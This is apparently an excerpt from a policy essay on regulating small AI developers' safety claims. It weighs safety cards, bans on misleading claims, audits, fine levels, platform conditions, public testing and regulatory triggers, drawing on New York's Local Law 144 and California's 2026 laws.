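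The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that the proposal violates the First Amendment because the FTC would judge which outputs are accurate enough, and those judgements would depend on viewpoint. It also fears that vague wording would let officials pressure developers informally. The consumer group NCLC objects in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the FTC wrongly treats any attempt to correct discrimination as ideology. Keith Fentonmiller objects in Techdirt that the proposal doesn't identify any deceived consumers.

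ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstands how developers build AI systems. Rozado's results support this. The base models he tested, which had not been trained as assistants, often gave incoherent answers, so there is no usable "unsteered" model to compare a product with. Every chatbot people use reflects someone's choices about how it should answer.

The objection about viewpoints is strongest for disputes over values. If a developer makes its chatbot give the wrong date for an election, the FTC can check the answer against the record. But to judge a chatbot's argument for a higher minimum wage, the agency would first have to decide what an undistorted answer looks like. The FTC could avoid that by checking only whether the model matches its developer's disclosures. It could compare Arya's answers with Gab's promise of "conservative principles"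 without deciding whether those principles are right, though it would still have to decide which answers count as conservative.

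## What oversight would be proportionate?

One light form of oversight is to compare a chatbot's answers with its developer's promises, as the FTC could do with Arya. Governments could go much further and require a licence before anyone releases a model. The right amount of oversight for a ten-person developer depends on what a measure would reveal, what it would cost, who would enforce it and how easily a dishonest company could avoid it.

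| Option | What it would reveal | Cost to a ten-person developer | Who enforces it | Easiest way to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety card | Parent models, tests done, known gaps | A day or two of work | Hosting sites or a regulator | Tick the boxes without testing |
| Ban on misleading safety statements | Nothing until someone checks | Nothing, or the cost of evidence for each claim | Consumer protection agencies | Use vague words |
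| Random audits | Whether published results hold up | Staff time, plus the auditor's fee unless the state pays | A regulator | Argue that the rule doesn't apply |
| Conditions set by platforms, buyers or insurers | Whatever they ask for | Paperwork, sometimes a premium | The platform, buyer or insurer | Go elsewhere |
| Publicly funded testing | Comparable failure rates | Almost nothing | A public laboratory | Train on the test |
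| Legal protection for researchers | Failures that nobody else looked for | Almost nothing | Courts | Block the researchers' accounts |

### A standard safety card

Chae and colleagues drafted a form for open-weight models that consists mostly of tick-boxes. After a note on scope, it asks for:

1. the model's size, intended uses and access to tools
2. its heritage, including any model that wrote its training examples or scored its answers
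3. how the developer aligned it, and whether people or another AI gave the feedback
4. how it behaved when testers asked for harmful things directly, through role-play or over several turns
5. benchmark results (optional)
6. known failures and anything the developer didn't test
7. a notice that the card applies only to this release
8. links to the licence and usage policy

The fourth part would help most with derivative models. It has boxes to show whether the developer compared the new model's safety with the base model's and checked for deterioration. In Han and Takahashi's survey, only about one small derivative in twenty had a card that documented anything about safety. An engineer who had already run the tests could probably fill in the form in two days, which would cost $2,400 at $150 an hour.

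Chae and colleagues make benchmarks optional because they think outsiders can't understand a model's safety without knowing which other models shaped it. That is a good reason to ask about heritage, but a weak reason to leave out numbers. A developer could tick "Refuses suicide method requests" after trying three prompts. The form would be much more useful if developers had to state the number of trials and failures for any behaviour they advertise.

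The form also isn't meant for models that a company keeps on its own servers, as the counselling company does. It would be easy to adapt, since it mainly needs extra fields for the app's instructions and filters.

Critics point out that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform anyone. Chae and colleagues reply that model cards are read by technically capable developers. That is true of a base model's card, but users of a counselling app are unlikely to read one. The card would help those users mainly by giving journalists, clinicians and regulators something to check.

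### A ban on misleading safety statements

The frontier laws ban false statements only for the largest training runs and catastrophic risks. A general ban would cover any developer's false statements about how safely its model behaves. American consumer law already comes close to such a ban for companies that sell something. A new statute could extend it to hobbyists' free releases and require developers to publish their evidence when they make a claim.

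The evidence required would depend on what a developer chose to claim. A startup that made no safety claims would need none. One that wrote "we ran 300 conversations and found no failures" would need records of those conversations, while one that wrote that its model "never encourages self-harm" would need far more evidence. A developer that tested sensibly and turned out to be wrong should have a defence, as frontier developers do for reasonable statements made in good faith.

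Developers could avoid the ban by saying nothing or being vague. The ban therefore works better alongside a compulsory card, because everyone can see a blank or "not tested" on the card.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, makes audits compulsory for ordinary firms that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

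Few employers seem to have published anything. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) sent 155 student investigators to look for the documents of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if it largely determines the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer with no audit is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its recruiters have the final say.

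Enforcement was also weak. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (Office of the New York State Comptroller, 2025) covers the first two years. The city's consumer protection department relied mostly on complaints, and it received two. The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases.

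*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people who worked with the law, including auditors. It concludes that lobbying had narrowed the definition of a hiring tool so far that most companies considered themselves exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and the vendors that built the tools.

This evidence about compulsory audits is discouraging, but most of the faults were in the design. A law on safety claims could cover every developer that makes such a claim in public, so nobody would have to guess whether it applied. It could also fund inspectors to look for violations instead of waiting for complaints. Job applicants seldom complain because they rarely know that software rejected them, and a user in distress is just as unlikely to file a complaint about a chatbot. Auditors without the power to demand data would still have trouble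 getting it.

### How large a fine would have to be

Suppose a false safety claim earns a company $200,000. A regulator audits 5% of developers each year, and an audit catches a false claim 60% of the time. The company's chance of getting caught is:

0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03

A company that cares only about money will lie unless the expected fine exceeds the gain:

0.03 × fine > $200,000

fine > $6.7 million

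Real companies also worry about their reputations, and many false claims are honest mistakes. But the result depends heavily on audit quality. If all 17 of the comptroller's potential cases were real, the city's reviewers caught about 6% of them. At that rate, the fine would have to be about $68 million. New York's fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for each further day, which comes to roughly $550,000 for a full year.

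A startup that owns $1 million can't pay a $6.7 million fine. The most it can lose is $1 million, so a 3% chance of being fined has an expected cost of only $30,000. Raising the fine to $100 million wouldn't change this, because the company would go bankrupt either way, and its founders could then start another one. A very large fine might still frighten honest developers, who can't be sure that an auditor will agree with them.

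Raising the chance of detection works better.

| Arrangement | Chance of getting caught | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|
| Audit 5% of developers a year | 3% | $6.7 million |
| Audit 20% | 12% | $1.7 million |
| Audit 5%, while outside researchers independently test 25% equally well | 17.6% | $1.1 million |
| Check every developer before launch | 60% | $133,000 |

The last figure, $133,000, is so low because a company caught before launch never earns the $200,000. Its 40% chance of earning that money is worth $80,000 on average, which a 60% chance of a $133,000 fine cancels out. Many startups could pay a fine of this size. Even if one couldn't, the check would have stopped 60% of false claims before any user read them.

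At about $51,000 a test, testing 1,000 developers once a year would cost $51 million, compared with $2.6 million for testing a random 5% of them. It would make sense to reserve pre-launch checks for products that could seriously hurt someone and to rely on spot checks for the rest.

Requiring checks before launch also means defining a launch, since a startup may change its model every month. A full test after every change would be excessive. The company could rerun its own tests after small changes and pay for an outside check once a year or after replacing the base model.

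Another option is to require insurance or a bond, so that someone with money has to pay if the company can't. An insurer with $1 million at stake has a reason to test the assistant first. But finding an insurer is difficult, since some are excluding harm from AI.

### Platforms, buyers and insurers

Private companies can impose conditions faster than legislatures can. Chae and colleagues suggest that hosting sites such as Hugging Face could make people acknowledge a model's safety information before downloading it, show well-documented models more prominently, and remove models repeatedly linked to misuse.

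A site with more than three million models can automatically check whether a model card is complete, but not whether it is true. Excluding the 85.6% of models with fewer than 200 downloads would still leave around 470,000. A much higher cutoff would be more realistic, perhaps with a human reviewer for models advertised for use in health care or by children. Developers who disliked the conditions could upload their weights elsewhere.

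Hugging Face can't impose requirements on the counselling company, which keeps its weights private, but app stores can. Apple already tells developers of medical apps to disclose the data and method behind accuracy claims about health measurements, and it rejects apps whose accuracy it can't validate. Extending that rule to claims about self-harm would take Apple little effort and would cover nearly every counselling app on an iPhone. It would also give Apple, which makes AI products itself, more power over competitors.

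Large buyers have similar power. A hospital group, for example, could refuse to buy an assistant without first seeing its failure rate. But people who download a free app have no purchasing department to request that information, and they most need someone to request it for them.

### Public testing and protection for researchers

A public laboratory could test every popular counselling app with the same private questions and publish the results, much as NIST does for facial recognition. At the earlier estimates of $51,000 for a first test and $24,000 for each later one, testing 100 apps would cost about $2.4 million a year. Startups would not have to pay and could not choose a lenient auditor. Like private auditors, the testers would need to use ordinary customer accounts.

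Protecting independent researchers costs even less. A company's terms of use may forbid automated testing, and a researcher who breaks them risks losing their account or being sued. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It also may not cover testing how a chatbot answers a suicidal user, which may not count as security research.

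*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. A statute could make the first promise binding on every company. It should still forbid researchers to collect other users' conversations, and could require them to warn the company before publishing anything dangerous. The second promise is harder to turn into law because companies could still mistake researchers' accounts for spam and block them.

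Researchers test what interests them, so they would rarely test obscure products. But their work makes every other penalty more effective, as the table of fines shows.

In September 2026 California adopted what the governor's office calls the nation's first standards for independent audits and assessments of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026). Common standards make it harder to sell a lenient audit as a serious one, though small developers would still have to find the money for an audit.

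### What should trigger heavier duties?

A card and a duty not to mislead are cheap enough to apply to nearly everyone. Audits and checks before launch need a trigger.

| Trigger | Would it cover the counselling company? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No | Says little about the harm a small product can do |
| Revenue or research spending | No | Misses small companies with vulnerable users |
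| Measured capability | Probably not | Rewards developers for not looking |
| Number of users | Only once it is popular | Developers of open-weight models can't count their users |
| Sensitivity of use | Yes | Loose definitions can cover trivial uses |

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give several reasons to distrust training compute as a trigger for regulation, even for the largest developers. OpenAI's o1-mini beat many larger models at coding, although its training almost certainly fell below the usual threshold. Training compute also doesn't measure how much models improve when they have more time to think about each answer. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the compute used to produce synthetic training data.

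One objection to a capability trigger is that it imposes new duties on a developer that finds a dangerous ability but not on one that never tests for it. Regulators could reduce this problem by running the tests themselves, but they would first need to agree on which abilities matter and how to measure them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also criticise triggers based on use. Texas considered a bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects people's access to jobs, banking, health care and other services. They argue that the bill defined a decision so broadly that advertising a job on social media might have counted. This objection is strong against that bill but weaker against a rule that covers a short list of uses. California's new rule for clinical decision tools, for example, requires developers to take reasonable steps against known or predictable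 bias, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

A company can try to escape a narrow list by relabelling its product, for example by calling a "counselling assistant" a "wellness companion" without changing the model. The trigger should therefore also depend on what people use the product for. If 1% of conversations involve suicide or self-harm, the product is in sensitive use, however the company describes it.

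In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) combine several triggers. They rate a system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of errors in its field, and its purpose and safety record, and the highest rating decides its tier. Training compute can raise the capability rating but not lower it. They want to limit who can use powerful AI rather than check claims, but their rule is useful here because a low score on one measure can't cancel a high score on another. However, their examples of high-consequence fields include defence, infrastructure and financial markets but not mental health, so a regulator that copied their list could still overlook the counselling company.

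### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. The rules would cover the developer's whole operation, including how it guards its secrets, screens its staff and uses models internally.

Supporters of regulating AI developers rather than individual models compare developers to banks, where poor day-to-day management can suddenly make a safe product dangerous, and contrast them with drug makers, whose products don't become riskier after leaving the factory. Regulating the company also avoids arguments about when an updated model becomes a new one, because the developer reports at regular intervals and after major decisions. A company might split itself up to stay below the threshold for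 regulation, but courts and regulators already have ways of treating related firms as one.

The proposal deliberately leaves out small developers. The counselling company might spend $2 million a year in total, one five-hundredth of the suggested threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the exemption protects startups and lets regulators concentrate on the frontier. But they concede that dangerous abilities might spread to models well behind it, and that they "do not have any very good answer" to how governments should regulate those. If only a few firms were involved, a second set of rules for companies might work. Otherwise, they consider heavy spending to make infrastructure more resilient and strict limits on possessing and using such models, though they fear the limits would threaten personal liberty.

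Regulating the company rather than each version of its product could be useful even on a small scale. If a small company offers a counselling assistant, for example, a regulator could require it to name someone responsible for its safety claims, keep test records for several years, and report serious failures in any version. The regulator would not have to approve each version, and the duties would still apply if the company switched to a different model.

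Combining these ideas, duties could differ between developers like this:

| Developer | Safety card | Evidence for claims | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with a rarely downloaded model | Names the parent model; "not tested" is an acceptable answer | Only for claims they choose to make | None |
| Maker of a popular open-weight model | Full card, with trials and failures | Yes | Spot checks |
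| Counselling company | Full card, including the app's instructions | Yes | Before launch, then yearly |

### Objections from open-source developers and small firms

A test costs the same whatever the size of the company, so a $51,000 test would take 2.5% of a $2 million budget but only 0.01% of a $500 million one. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that many state bills burden even small developers with no ties to the states concerned. The firm has an interest in the outcome because it invests in AI startups, but fixed costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. Public testing would remove most of this cost, and a grant could cover the rest. A company that can't afford to test a product for people in crisis could also sell a less dangerous product instead.

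Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, offers some evidence that regulation can favor incumbents. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) followed more than 27,000 websites. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of outside technology vendors fell by 15% for European visitors, and concentration among those vendors rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. By the end of the year, these effects had faded overall but persisted in advertising. Rules on AI could have a similar effect if business customers decided that only large suppliers were safe to buy from. Public test results might counter this by letting an unknown startup show that its assistant was better than a famous one.

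Mullin (2026) argues in *California's AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible* that developers can't comply with a bill that would require them to identify the copyrighted works in their training data. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually has no way to find out what those works are. The safety card handles this better because it accepts "unknown" as an answer to its question about synthetic data, and a truthful "unknown" still gives a buyer some information.

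One objection is that developers can't control later users. Anyone who downloads a model can change it, and its developer may never hear about it. In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) concludes that open-source developers should not be exempt from regulation, but that their duties should match what they actually know and control. This is a good test for the options above. A developer controls its own model card and the tests it runs before release, so the objection has little force against a duty to make accurate claims, though it has a lot of force against a duty to keep every copy safe.

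A badge or a completed form may persuade people that a model is safer than it is. Chae and colleagues reply that selective disclosure becomes harder when the card, usage policy and licence have to agree. This isn't very convincing, because the same developer writes all three. Their recommendation to add outside audits and independent tests is more persuasive. Publishing failure rates instead of badges would also help, because a figure such as "6 failures in 2,000" is hard to mistake for a guarantee.

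### What they won in California

Open-source developers got two California bills changed in 2026. The changes show how lawmakers can adapt a rule to developers who don't control their users, though neither bill was about alignment claims.

A 2025 law requires providers of operating systems to ask for users' ages and pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this fairly easily, but many versions of Linux come from volunteers and have no central accounts. AB 1856 exempts distributors from this requirement if their licence lets people copy, redistribute and modify the software. It passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 69–0 in August (CyberInsider, 2026). EFF's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026) called the exemption a "definite win" for open-source developers, but found it unclear what happens when a company builds an open-source system into a commercial product.

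The second was SB 1000, which amended the California AI Transparency Act. The act requires developers of AI that generates images, video or audio to embed hidden labels in the output. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, developers had to revoke a licence if they learned that the licensee had removed the labelling feature. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image company Black Forest Labs objected that open-source licences are irrevocable, and that the law already applies directly to people who modify and deploy a model.

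Some people in the open-source community disagreed with the coalition's argument. The Software Freedom Conservancy (2026) published a template letter for hobbyists who wanted to dispute it.

The final law, which took effect on 30 September, no longer makes revocation compulsory. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a developer who knows that an identifiable licensee has broken the rules has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must report which it did. If it doesn't, the developer tells the attorney general. Developers have no duty to monitor licensees. They can also point users to someone else's label-checking tool instead of building their own.

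The same procedure would suit safety claims. If the base model's developer learned that the counselling company was advertising the base model's test results as its own, the developer could send the company a notice and, if nothing changed, report it. The developer wouldn't have to monitor everyone who had downloaded the model.

The act used to cover only systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 removed that threshold, so small developers lost their exemption too. *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a commentary on an August draft, estimated that the old rule reached perhaps a dozen companies. It argued that the new definition would cover someone who uploads a fine-tuned image model as a hobby.

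The commentary also warned about a separate rule, due to start in January 2027, that bars hosting sites from knowingly offering models that lack the labels. Penalties are $5,000 per violation, counted daily, so a cautious site might block uploads from small developers instead of examining each model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its labelling step in an afternoon. The law requires labels that are extremely hard to remove, but only as far as technically feasible, so a hobbyist has to guess what is enough.
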